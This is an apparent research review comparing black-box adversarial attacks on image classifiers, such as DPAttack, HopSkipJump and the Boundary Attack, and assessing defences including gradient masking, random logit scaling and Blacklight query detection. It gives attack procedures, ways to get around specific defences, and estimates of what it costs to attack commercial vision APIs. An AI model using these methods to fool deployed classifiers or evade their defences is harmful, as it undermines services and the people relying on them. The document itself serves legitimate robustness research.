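DPAttack builds its starting direction from the image itself, without queries. It divides the image into small squares, splits each into waves of different frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, and measures how much the strength of each wave varies between squares. It then generates random waves with the same variation, turns them back into an image, and keeps only the sign of the change to each entry.

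There is mixed evidence that networks are most sensitive to the kinds of waves that vary most in natural images. On a vision transformer, the correlation between variation and sensitivity was 0.81 for brightness and about 0.9 for the two colour channels. On ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 for colour but only 0.03 for brightness, the channel the networks were most sensitive to.

The starting directions still work well. On ResNet-50, the average L-infinity distance to the boundary was 0.078 along them, compared with 0.363 along a random Gaussian direction and 0.518 along RayS's starting direction.

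DPAttack then improves the direction by flipping signs, but it divides the image differently from RayS. Equal blocks often cut across regions where the starting direction has a uniform sign. Flipping such a block can help in one part and hurt in another, so the effects partly cancel. Pattern-driven optimisation, the search part of DPAttack, treats each unbroken run of equal signs as a unit. It works as follows:

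1. Arrange the runs in a hierarchy, from large groups down to single runs.
2. Flip two neighbouring groups separately and query the model on both results at the current distance.
3. If both still fool the model, keep the one with the closer boundary. If only one does, compare it with an earlier candidate that also succeeded alone. If neither does, keep the current direction.
4. Move on to smaller groups.

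An ImageNet image with about 150,000 entries has roughly 20,000 runs if the squares are 4 pixels wide and 6,000 if they are 16 pixels wide.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues prove that, after any number of queries, pattern-driven optimisation matches the gradient's sign on average at least as well as a search using equal blocks. The proof assumes that neighbouring gradient entries tend to share a sign and that the starting direction is already slightly better than chance. They also bound the number of queries needed to isolate a region of b entries where the gradient has a uniform sign. Dividing the image equally takes at least about log2(d/b) steps, while the pattern-driven search takes about as many steps as there are runs overlapping the region.

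In their measurements, the first number was 16 to 17 and the second was close to 1. But among the largest 2% of gradient entries, the average region contained only one entry in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers. A region with one entry can overlap only one run, so a value near 1 is weak evidence that the runs follow the gradient's pattern. With the same starting direction and number of queries, the pattern-driven search agreed better with the true gradient's sign than equal blocks did, which is a more convincing result.

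The following success rates are for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet images and an L-infinity budget of 0.05. ADBA, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison, works like RayS but compares two directions at a time instead of precisely measuring the distance to the decision boundary along each one.

| Query limit | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
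| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This version of DPAttack uses about 15 queries per image to choose the size of the squares. With a fixed size, the attack succeeded on 37% of images within ten queries. DPAttack's lead was much smaller on an adversarially trained ImageNet model, where it succeeded with a fixed size on 50.5% of images within 1,000 queries, compared with 45.0% for ADBA and 44.5% for RayS.

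## What the missing information costs in queries and success

The most direct way to measure how much missing information hinders an attack is to attack the same model with the same perturbation budget and change only what the model returns. Ilyas and colleagues came close to this in 2018, when they attacked Inception-v3 with randomly chosen target classes and an L-infinity budget of 0.05, and restricted the model's output in two stages.

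| What the model returned | Images | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding all but the top score multiplied the median query count by 4.3, and hiding that score as well multiplied it by another factor of 54. The success rates are harder to compare because the last row covers only 100 images. Its true rate could be from about 84% to 96%, so it may not differ from the rate in the row above.

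Both factors depend heavily on the particular attacks that Ilyas and colleagues used. Their label-only attack is the top-score attack with each score replaced by an average over 50 noisy copies of the image. A gradient estimate therefore takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 queries instead of 50, which accounts for nearly all of the factor of 54. If the substitute had needed fewer queries, the missing score would have seemed much less valuable.

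The factor of 4.3 has a similar explanation. The all-scores attack starts at the original image, while the top-score attack starts at an image of the target class. The top-score attack then reduces the permitted distance from 0.5 to 0.05, in steps of at most 0.001 with the published settings. Even a run without setbacks needs 450 gradient estimates, or 22,500 queries, which is about twice the all-scores median.

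The experiment includes no gradient-level attack, but it allows a rough estimate of what exact gradients would save. At 50 queries per gradient estimate, 11,550 queries amount to 231 steps. An attacker with exact gradients would need one forward and one backward pass per step, and presumably fewer steps, since each would go in a better direction.

### Early comparisons with gradient-level attacks

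In 2017, Chen and colleagues compared score-level and gradient-level attacks by running ZOO and the Carlini-Wagner attack on the same networks. The two attacks minimise almost the same objective, so they differ mainly in how they get the gradient. Each pair of figures in the table lists Carlini-Wagner first and ZOO second.

| Test | Success | Average L2 size | Minutes per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
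| MNIST, untargeted | 100% / 100% | 1.48 / 1.50 | 0.48 / 1.38 |
| MNIST, targeted | 100% / 98.9% | 2.01 / 1.99 | 0.53 / 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100% / 100% | 0.180 / 0.200 | 0.20 / 3.43 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100% / 96.8% | 0.380 / 0.399 | 0.16 / 3.95 |
| Inception-v3, untargeted | 100% / 88.9% | 0.37 / 1.20 | not given / about 20 |

On small images ZOO is nearly as good. (Its slightly smaller average in the second row may only mean that the average leaves out the images on which it failed.)

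ZOO did much worse on Inception-v3, with perturbations three times as large. The small search space was probably a bigger handicap than the limit of 1,500 iterations. ZOO searched over just 3,072 unknowns, about 1% of the input's dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 entries, so there ZOO could change every pixel independently. Chen and colleagues expected ZOO to improve on Inception-v3 with more iterations, and pointed out that it had measured only 192,000 slopes, fewer than the image has entries. But that was enough to measure each unknown about 62 times, compared with about 42 times in a single CIFAR-10 run of 1,000 iterations.

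Using scores instead of gradients also increases the number of queries far more than the running time. On MNIST, ZOO made 256 queries per iteration and could take three times as many iterations as Carlini and Wagner's attack, which amounts to up to 768 queries for every step of the gradient-level attack. Yet it took only about three times as long, presumably because a graphics processor can handle many queries at once.

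The classic comparison for hard-label attacks is by Brendel and colleagues, also from 2017. They counted how many forward and backward passes through ResNet-50 each attack needed, averaged over 20 images. The last column below gives the root-mean-square change per input entry, based on the median over 250 images.

| Attack | Setting | Forward passes | Backward passes | Typical change per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
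| DeepFool | gradient-level | 7 | 37 | 0.00027 |
| Carlini and Wagner | gradient-level | 16,000 | 16,000 | 0.00047 |
| Boundary Attack | hard-label | 1,200,000 | 0 | 0.00032 |

The Boundary Attack did well at keeping perturbations small. In untargeted attacks on five networks, its perturbations were at most 28% longer than those of the best gradient-level attack, and on CIFAR-10 they were slightly shorter. In targeted attacks, they were longer than those of Carlini and Wagner's attack on all three networks compared, with the largest gap, 32%, on VGG-19.

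How many more passes an attack needs when it sees only labels depends on which gradient-level attack it is compared with. The Boundary Attack needed about 27,000 times as many passes as DeepFool but only 38 times as many as Carlini and Wagner's attack. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed about 730 times as many passes as DeepFool, even though both had access to the same information, and DeepFool also found smaller perturbations on ResNet-50.

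Full convergence is also a very demanding goal. All three typical changes are smaller than an eighth of one brightness step, so saving the result as an ordinary image file would probably erase most of the perturbation.

### Why a fixed budget changes the verdict

Garcia and colleagues state in the abstract of their 2023 paper that hard-label attacks perform comparably to attacks that use the full gradient. An experiment in the appendix contradicts this for a robust model. They attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, with an L-infinity budget of 0.031.

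| Attack | Images misclassified | Share of originally correct images fooled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | – |
| HopSkipJump (hard-label) | 24.0% | 12% |
| RayS (hard-label) | 30.6% | 20% |
| AutoAttack (mainly gradient-level) | 56.0% | 49% |

The paper labels the first row only "Benign", but 13.2% is almost certainly the network's error rate before any attack. AutoAttack's 56.0% fits this reading because it leaves 44.0% accuracy, the same figure other researchers have measured for this network. The last column removes the original errors, which widens the gap. By that measure, AutoAttack fooled about two and a half times as many images as RayS and four times as many as HopSkipJump.

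The comparison is slightly uneven because AutoAttack could try four different attacks on each image, while RayS and HopSkipJump are each a single attack. The paper's table also lists two gradient-level attacks with success rates of 99.0% and 99.8%, but these limit a measure of perceived difference instead of the L-infinity norm. Their average L-infinity changes were seven to nine times the budget, so their success rates shouldn't be ranked with the others.

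More queries would help the hard-label attacks, but perhaps not much. The paper's main experiments allow 25,000 queries. In another test, which allowed 40,000 queries on 500 images, HopSkipJump reached a 27.2% success rate on the robust network. It reached 100% on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The claim of comparable performance therefore holds only for the ordinary network.

Brendel and colleagues' result is compatible with this one because theirs is a distance and this one is a success rate. A perturbation that is slightly too large makes the distance only slightly worse, but it counts as a complete failure in the success rate.

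The reported gap between two attacks can depend heavily on whether the experimenter compares distances or success rates. On the two-pixel classifier, the HopSkipJump step in the previous section ended 0.239 from the original input, while the closest boundary point is 0.2 away. The hard-label attack's distance is therefore about 20% worse than that of an attack with the exact gradient. With an L2 budget of 0.21, however, the success rates would be 0% for the hard-label attack and 100% for the gradient attack. With enough further steps, the hard-label attack would also get below 0.21, and the difference in success would disappear.

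On ordinary networks, the nearest adversarial examples are usually well inside the perturbation budget. In Brendel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the Boundary Attack typically changed each entry by about 0.0024, far less than the 0.031 that Garcia and colleagues allowed. An attack can therefore use a much larger perturbation than necessary and still succeed. Adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther from the images, so for many of them it lies close to the edge of the budget, and an attack that uses even slightly more perturbation than necessary can fail.

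When Garcia and colleagues removed the L-infinity limit in a follow-up test, RayS succeeded on 83.2% of the images with an average perturbation of 0.041, and HopSkipJump on 74.8% with an average of 0.058. In many of their earlier failures, the hard-label attacks had therefore fooled the robust network, but with perturbations that exceeded the limit.

### BlackboxBench

Larger benchmarks can remove some of these inconsistencies by running every attack on the same images and models. BlackboxBench, by Zheng and colleagues, includes 13 hard-label and 16 score-level attacks. It tests them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in targeted and untargeted settings, under both L2 and L-infinity norms, for a total of 630 hard-label and 988 score-level evaluations.

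CISA, the best hard-label attack, and MCG, the best score-level attack, both use surrogate models to guide their queries. Among the hard-label attacks without surrogates, random search did better than gradient estimation in untargeted L-infinity attacks, and RayS was the strongest attack of this type. Hard-label attacks improved fairly steadily from 2017 to 2022. Before 2022, most score-level attacks improved by either succeeding more often or needing fewer queries, but not both. Attacks with surrogates then improved on both.

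However, BlackboxBench is better at ranking attacks within a setting than at measuring the difference between settings. Its main results give success rates and query counts for both kinds of attack, but its more detailed tests use a different measure for each. Zheng and colleagues plot success against the number of queries for score-level attacks, but for hard-label attacks they plot how far the perturbation has shrunk, measured as a mean squared error, so the curves can't be compared directly.

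They also vary the perturbation budget only for score-level attacks, arguing that a budget doesn't apply to hard-label attacks, which start with a large perturbation and shrink it. This argument is unconvincing because an experimenter can stop such an attack at any point and check whether the perturbation fits the budget, as Garcia and colleagues did. Such a test would be useful because success can depend heavily on the budget. In the score-level results, the best attack succeeded on only 31% of images with a budget of 1/255, while with 32/255 every attack reached 100% except NES, which reached 79%. If a comparison between settings used only the larger budget, attacks in both could succeed on close to 100% of images, and access to scores would appear to give no advantage.

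The way queries are counted can favour one type of attack. When Zheng and colleagues compared the number of queries used on individual images, they left out those on which a hard-label attack failed to find a starting point. For score-level attacks, they kept the images on which the attack failed at the start and recorded them as taking zero queries. Averages computed this way would understate how many queries score-level attacks use.

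The choice of images also affects the results. Some images were hard for every attack, and the ones Zheng and colleagues inspected lay far from the decision boundary. Results for single images varied widely, but averages over 1,000 images, one per class, barely changed across the five different samples the team drew. Brendel and colleagues' pass counts are much less certain because they come from 20 images.

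BlackboxBench doesn't rank gradient-level attacks. Its only direct comparison with them plots the paths of PGD and NES in two dimensions for a few easy, medium and hard images. The NES paths look smooth, while the PGD paths loop near the boundary. Zheng and colleagues use this difference to explain why PGD succeeds more often, but flattening the paths distorts distances and angles, so the plots are weak evidence. AttackBench ranks only gradient-level attacks, so neither benchmark ranks them against the other kinds.

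### What a ratio between settings measures

Ideally, the ratio would compare the best possible attack in each setting. An experiment compares two particular attacks, so the measured difference depends on how well researchers have learned to use each kind of information.

Two attacks with access to the same model outputs can differ in query count about as much as two attacks in different settings. ZOO averaged about 2.2 million queries in Tu and colleagues' targeted test, roughly 190 times the median for Ilyas and colleagues' all-scores attack, although both attacks use all the scores. Ilyas and colleagues' label-only attack needed 234 times as many queries as their all-scores attack. They declined to compare their all-scores attack directly with ZOO because ZOO minimises an L2 distance, although elsewhere in the paper they claim to be two to three orders of magnitude more efficient. Comparing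 their label-only attack with ZOO in 2018 would have made it seem that hiding the scores had almost no effect on the number of queries needed.

Suya and colleagues reported in 2023 that the best hard-label attack succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks with access to all the scores almost always succeeded. The 20% figure matches their targeted experiments, so the comparison is fair only if the score-level result is also for targeted attacks. Their own attack, which used only the top score, succeeded just over 30% of the time, and they expect that better methods could improve on that.

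They recommend comparing a new attack with older ones given the same resources. For instance, when they added surrogates to the Square Attack, it needed 95% fewer queries, even though the target returned the same kind of output.

Query counts also leave out computation on the attacker's own machine, such as the attack on the surrogates. Suya and colleagues argue that researchers should report this local computing time alongside query counts, and they found that the ranking of query-based attacks can change when they are compared by time instead of queries.

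Transfer attacks need no queries, and researchers usually compare them by giving each the same number of iterations. Compared this way, SMI-FGSM did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM in targeted attacks on DenseNet201, an image network. But MIDI-FGSM is nearly twice as fast per iteration, and it did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of images. With enough iterations, MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and this still took less time than 40 iterations of a third attack, Admix-FGSM.

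More computation doesn't always help, however. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, the success of one transfer attack peaked after about ten iterations, even though its loss on the surrogates kept improving. Success on the surrogates wasn't a useful guide to when to stop either, because it reached 100% almost at once, long before success on the target levelled off.

Counting forward and backward passes is a reasonable way to compare attacks for an experimenter who owns the model, but it understates the difficulty for an outsider. DeepFool, a gradient-level attack, runs its 44 passes on the attacker's own copy of the model, where no one limits or records them. If the target is a remote service, the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million passes are queries that the operator can count, charge for or refuse.

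### How far the gap has narrowed

Untargeted L-infinity attacks on ordinary networks can now achieve far more with labels alone than early results suggested. In 2018, the bandit attack of Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry used all the scores and succeeded on 95.4% of images within 10,000 queries, with a budget of 0.05 on Inception-v3. In 2026, DPAttack used only labels and succeeded on 97.5% within 1,000 queries, with the same budget on ResNet-50. Inception-v3 is harder to attack, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the bandit attack needed only about 1.7 times as many queries on it as on ResNet-50 in Cheng and colleagues' L2 tests.

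This doesn't mean that labels are now as good as scores, because score-level attacks have improved too. DPAttack succeeded on 55% of images within 50 queries, so its median is below 50. The "few dozen queries" that *Random Logit Scaling* gives for the Square Attack may be about right for a budget as large as 0.05. If so, query counts for typical images are now of a similar order of magnitude in both settings, whereas they differed by a factor of more than 200 in Ilyas and colleagues' targeted attacks.

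Scores still seem to help when the attacker wants a small L2 perturbation. GSBA^K, a score-level attack from 2025, succeeded on 99.6% of images in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 within 10,000 queries and an L2 budget of 4. After the same number of queries, the best version of ARS-OPT, a hard-label attack from the same year, had an average L2 perturbation of 3.92 on Inception-v4 and 3.99 on the Swin Transformer. Many of its perturbations must therefore have been larger than 4, unless nearly all were the same size. The two attacks were tested on different networks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

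In targeted attacks, GSBA^K succeeded on 71.6% of images within 10,000 queries and on 98.6% within 40,000, again with a budget of 4. After 20,000 queries, ARS-OPT's average perturbation was 7.38 on Inception-v4 but 3.79 on the Swin Transformer. The Swin Transformer average is below GSBA^K's budget, so the gap between score-level and hard-label attacks may be small on some networks even for targeted attacks.

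The largest known gap is on adversarially trained models, where AutoAttack was 25 percentage points ahead of RayS in Garcia and colleagues' test. With 1,000 queries, DPAttack beat RayS by only 6 points on an adversarially trained ImageNet model. A similar improvement on Mądry and colleagues' network would close about a quarter of the gap.

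## Whether withholding gradients or scores protects a model

The less a model reveals, the more queries an attack on it usually takes, so an operator might protect a model by revealing as little as possible. The case for doing so rests on four claims:

1. Attacks fail if the attacker has no useful gradient.
2. A service that returns scores can distort them enough to stop score-level attacks without changing any labels.
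3. Attacks that use only labels need too many queries to be affordable.
4. Deployed services return only labels, so these expensive attacks are the ones that matter in practice.

### Models with useless gradients

An operator can deny attackers the gradient by keeping the weights secret. A designer can also make the gradient useless to attackers who have the weights, a technique called gradient masking. Masking hides adversarial examples from gradient-level attacks but doesn't remove them.

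Suppose the two-pixel classifier rounds each pixel to one decimal before it computes the margin. Very small changes to the original input (0.5, 0.5) now have no effect, so the gradient is (0, 0). An attacker with the weights can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient, which gives (3, 4) again. The usual step leads to (0.38, 0.34), which the classifier rounds to (0.4, 0.3), where the margin is −0.1 and the label is B. The rounding also makes the model slightly more fragile, because the nearest inputs with label B are now just past (0.45, 0.35), about 0.16 away instead of 0.2.

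*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) turned this idea into a general attack. The attack runs the forward pass as usual, but in the backward pass it replaces the component that masks the gradient with a smooth approximation. If the component barely changes the image, as with rounding or noise removal, the approximation can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The paper uses different methods for two other kinds of masking. If a defence randomly transforms each image, the attacker averages the gradient over many transformations. If a defence runs such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes, the attacker uses a change of variable that bypasses the chain.

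They then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers had claimed robustness even against attackers with the weights. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks reduced the accuracy of six of these to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh to 55%. The two defences that didn't mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and they kept 47% and 15%. (The datasets and perturbation budgets varied, so these figures don't rank the defences.)

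The best-known case of gradient masking is older. Defensive distillation uses a softmax that divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before turning the logits into probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Train a network at a high temperature.
2. Train a second network of the same design, also at temperature T, to reproduce the probabilities of the first.
3. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

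At a softmax temperature of T = 100, a network needs a gap of 100 between two logits to produce the probabilities 0.731 and 0.269. If the temperature then drops to 1, the same gap saturates the probabilities, and the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. According to Brendel and colleagues, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5% in early tests. It returned to almost 100% when attackers differentiated the logits instead of the cross-entropy.

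An attacker who sees only labels doesn't need this repair, because dividing the logits by a constant never changes the label. Brendel and colleagues ran the fast gradient sign method and their Boundary Attack on ordinary and distilled networks. The table gives the typical change per input entry, computed from their median squared distances.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
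|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.205 | fails | 0.0050 | fails |
| Boundary Attack | 0.060 | 0.065 | 0.0024 | 0.0036 |

Distillation made the Boundary Attack's perturbations 8% larger on MNIST and about 50% larger on CIFAR-10. Even after that increase, the CIFAR-10 perturbations were only 0.0036, which is less than one brightness step.

### A test for masked gradients

These results give researchers a way to check claims of robustness. More access can't hurt the best possible attacker, so if a model resists gradient-level attacks but falls to score-level or hard-label ones, something is wrong with its gradients or with the way the tester used them. Athalye and colleagues list this as one of five warning signs. The others are:

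- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks with an unlimited perturbation budget don't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples within the budget where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the Square Attack beat the best gradient attack by two percentage points, which may only mean that the gradient attack was imperfect. The gap was much larger on the distilled networks, where one attack failed completely while the other found perturbations of nearly normal size.

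A hard-label attack is a better check than a score-level one because masking can make the scores uninformative too. Brendel and colleagues point out that some training methods surround each image with a plateau on which the scores hardly change. Finite differences there are as useless as the gradient, but the label still changes at the plateau's edge. If the hard-label attack also fails, however, the model may be robust, or both attacks may be too weak.

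### Distorted scores

A service whose customers need confidence scores can't withhold them, but it can falsify them slightly. *Random Logit Scaling* proposes multiplying all the logits by a random positive number, drawn anew for each query. This keeps the classes in the same order, so the predicted label doesn't change.

Suppose an attacker queries the two-pixel classifier at (0.5, 0.5) and the service draws m = 1.5. This raises the margin from 1 to 1.5, and the service reports a probability of 0.818 for A. The attacker then lowers the second pixel by 0.01, which reduces the true margin to 0.96, but the service draws m = 6 and reports a probability of 0.997, so the step seems to have hurt the attack when it actually helped. If m is uniform between 0.5 and 10, the attacker ranks these two inputs correctly only about 52% of the time.

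Earlier defences add random noise to the input (Random Noise Defense), to the network's internal features (Randomized Feature Defense) or to the logits (Boundary Defense). Unlike scaling, noise can change the predicted label, so it lowers accuracy. *Random Logit Scaling* compares these defences on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with 1,000 images, an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The last three columns give the success rates of score-level attacks.

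| Defence | Change in accuracy (points) | NES | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise on the input | −2.1 | 83.8% | 75.5% | 52.2% |
| Noise on internal features | −0.2 | 79.6% | 77.5% | 58.0% |
| Noise on the logits | −2.2 | 78.4% | 87.8% | 76.5% |
| Scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 59.6% | 24.5% |
| Scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 56.9% | 48.5% | 21.4% |

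Scaling clearly does best, but the Square Attack still succeeds on almost half the images. When it succeeds against the wider range of m, it needs only 14 queries on average, too few for the scores to guide it much. Its first perturbation already uses the whole budget, so it probably changes many of these labels almost by chance, and distorting the scores cannot prevent that.

Attackers can also adapt, most simply by submitting each input several times and averaging the answers. With m between 0.5 and 10, an attacker on the toy classifier would have to average more than 300 reported margins per input before the random error shrank to the difference between 1 and 0.96. Larger steps need fewer repeats. In tests on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, ten repeats per input raised the Square Attack's success rate against scaling from 40.5% to 55.5%, or from 36.3% to 42.5% with the wider range. Against the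 weaker of two input-noise settings, the success rate rose from 56.8% to 82.7%.

Instead of averaging, an attacker can use information in the scores that scaling doesn't change. The service multiplies all the logits by the same m, so the ratio of two differences between logits doesn't depend on m. Croce and Hein's DLR loss is such a ratio. With a third class whose logit is −1, the loss is −0.5 at the original input and about −0.49 after the attacker lowers the second pixel by 0.01, whatever m the service draws. *Random Logit Scaling* argues that the defence works against score-level attacks in general because it corrupts the information that all their objectives use, but the DLR loss is an exception. The attacker can use it directly if the service returns the scaled logits, as the paper assumes. If the service returns probabilities, a large m can make the smaller ones round to zero, which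 prevents the attacker from recovering the ratio.

A defence without randomness can be even easier to get around. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) reshapes the scores so that the attacker's loss appears to rise where it really falls. One version reverses the slope everywhere, so an attacker can beat it by moving in the opposite direction. Another bends the loss into a wave with many false minima. *Random Logit Scaling* introduces an attack on this second version that reverses direction whenever it has made no progress for a set number of steps. With that limit set to ten steps, the attack raised the Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 81.4%, although successful attacks then took 2,946 queries on average instead of 115.

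These distortions can also make the scores less reliable for customers. The usual measure of this is the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. On CIFAR-10, scaling raised this error from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range of m and to 4.5% with the wider one. The wave version of AAA lowered it to 2.2%, because AAA also adjusts the scores for calibration.

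The more basic problem is that an attacker can ignore the scores. *Random Logit Scaling* concedes that the defence doesn't stop hard-label attacks but says that these need far more queries, thousands instead of dozens. That claim is out of date for untargeted L-infinity attacks, since DPAttack succeeded almost every time within 1,000 queries against the same kind of network and with the same budget. An attacker who faces distorted scores would do better to switch to DPAttack than to stay with the Square Attack. Distorting the scores should help more against targeted attacks and attacks with small L2 budgets, where scores still seem to give attackers an advantage.

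### What a label-only attack costs

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues reported that Clarifai, which sells image recognition, charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. Their label-only attack needed a median of 2.7 million queries, or about $6,500 per image, which few attackers would pay to get one picture misclassified.

Both the price and the number of queries have since fallen. Amazon Rekognition, a similar service from AWS, charges $1.00 per thousand images for the first million in a month and $0.80 per thousand for the next ones. Oracle charges $0.25 per thousand images for classification. The table shows what several attacks would cost at these prices. The first four are targeted, and DPAttack is untargeted.

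| Attack | Queries | Clarifai, 2018 | AWS | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, top label and its score | 49,624 | $119 | $50 | $12 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, label only | 2,700,000 | $6,480 | $2,360 | $675 |
| Boundary Attack | 69,509 | $167 | $70 | $17 |
| HopSkipJump | 12,625 | $30 | $13 | $3 |
| DPAttack | 1,000 | $2.40 | $1.00 | $0.25 |

The figures for the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump are medians from *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020), which tested both on an ImageNet network. The tests stopped each attack once the perturbation fit the budget, so the Boundary Attack needed far fewer queries than the 1.2 million it takes to converge. Google Cloud doesn't charge for the first 1,000 units each month (a unit is one feature applied to one image), so DPAttack's queries could be free there.

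These prices are a rough guide, since commercial models may be harder to fool than research models. On Clarifai's models, most of the perturbations Brendel and colleagues found had a typical change per entry between 0.03 and 0.1. Still, an attack would need hundreds of times as many queries as HopSkipJump to cost thousands of dollars at AWS.

Query limits are a bigger obstacle than prices. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry how many queries an outsider could submit to their system.

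| Queries allowed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

An attack that needs 2.7 million queries would be possible on at most 16.7% of these systems, one that needs 12,625 on at most 24.1%, and one that needs 50 on at most 44.4%. Hiding scores therefore helps most where the operator also limits queries, because the attack can then need more queries than the limit allows. On a system with unlimited queries, hiding scores only makes the attack slower and somewhat more expensive. The survey's respondents were volunteers, many recruited through social media and professional networks, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

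### Recognising an attack by its queries

An operator can also look for the attack itself. Query-based attacks submit many slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary customers rarely do. Comparing every new image with millions of earlier ones pixel by pixel would take too long, so Li and colleagues' system, Blacklight, compares short fingerprints instead:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear.
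2. Write the image as one long row of numbers and take every stretch of 20 consecutive numbers (50 for ImageNet images).
3. Turn each stretch into a hash, a scrambled number that nobody can practically convert back, using a secret value that the operator changes regularly.
4. Keep the 50 largest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
5. Flag the query if more than 25 of these hashes match the fingerprint of an earlier query.

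A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries and therefore 3,053 overlapping stretches of 20 entries. Changing one entry affects at most 20 of these stretches, or 0.7%, so the fingerprint usually stays the same or loses one hash. Two unrelated images have almost no hashes in common. In tests on four datasets, Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images.

Li and colleagues tested five targeted attacks on each dataset, and Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. The table shows the ImageNet results, and its last column gives the median number of queries each attack takes without a defence.

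| Attack | Setting | Queries before detection | Attack queries flagged | Queries to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECO | score-level | 2 | 99.9% | 3,066 |
| NES | score-level | 3 | 97.6% | 10,213 |
| NES with labels only | hard-label | 6 | 95.2% | over 100,000 |
| HopSkipJump | hard-label | 7 | 98.3% | 12,625 |
| Boundary Attack | hard-label | 48 | 94.9% | 69,509 |

The share of queries flagged matters because an attacker can switch accounts when the operator blocks one. Blacklight therefore rejects each suspicious query instead of banning the account, and no attack succeeded against this policy within 100,000 queries. An earlier detector, Stateful Detection, also detected every attack on CIFAR-10, but it flagged fewer than 2% of the queries, and attackers who kept going succeeded between 78% and 100% of the time.

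Blacklight detects score-level attacks at least as quickly as hard-label ones, so it gives an operator little reason to withhold scores. It detected both score-level attacks after two or three queries, far too early for them to have succeeded. But it can detect only attacks that leave the pattern it looks for, and an attack prepared on a surrogate, for example, may not leave it.

### What deployed services return

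Garcia and colleagues call the hard-label setting the "weakest, yet most realistic" threat model and say that scores would be impractical to obtain from real systems. Brendel and colleagues similarly argued in 2017 that real applications rarely give access to scores.

Several commercial image-recognition services have returned confidence scores along with labels. Clarifai returned a score for every class it identified, although Brendel and colleagues deliberately withheld these scores from the Boundary Attack when they attacked the service. In 2018, according to Ilyas and colleagues, Google Cloud Vision returned scores for up to ten classes, and a Clarifai model that detects unsuitable images returned a probability. Among their examples, only Google Photos showed labels without scores. More recently, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Image* has offered a list of labels with confidence scores so that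 customers can control which images to allow. Without the scores, a customer could not, for example, block an image at 95% confidence and send one at 60% to a human moderator.

For these services, the most realistic setting is therefore the one in which the attacker sees the top few scores. An untargeted attacker can use these almost as well as a full score vector. (Whether language-model services return the probabilities of individual tokens is a separate matter.)

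The hard-label setting is more realistic for products that act on a prediction without reporting it. Brendel and colleagues mention driverless cars, face recognition in security systems and voice assistants. If face recognition controls a door, for example, an outsider can see whether the door opens but not the system's confidence score.

Some systems reveal even less than a label. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 32.8% of respondents said that outsiders could submit inputs and see the outputs, 7.4% said that outsiders could submit inputs but not see the outputs, and 25.1% said that outsiders had no access at all. The survey counts both labels and scores as outputs, so it doesn't show which is more common.

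Only 4.1% of respondents let outsiders both query the system and access the model itself, while 34.6% allowed only queries, so most operators in the survey already withhold gradients. But 48.1% said they fine-tune models from third parties, and where the original model is public, an attacker can download it and use it as a close surrogate.

### Whether real attackers optimise

All four claims assume an attacker who searches systematically for a small perturbation. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers mostly use simple tactics instead, and that security teams have therefore given adversarial examples low priority.

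In a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 its detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority of the phishing pages among these were unlike anything in the training data. The team closely examined a few of the others and found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

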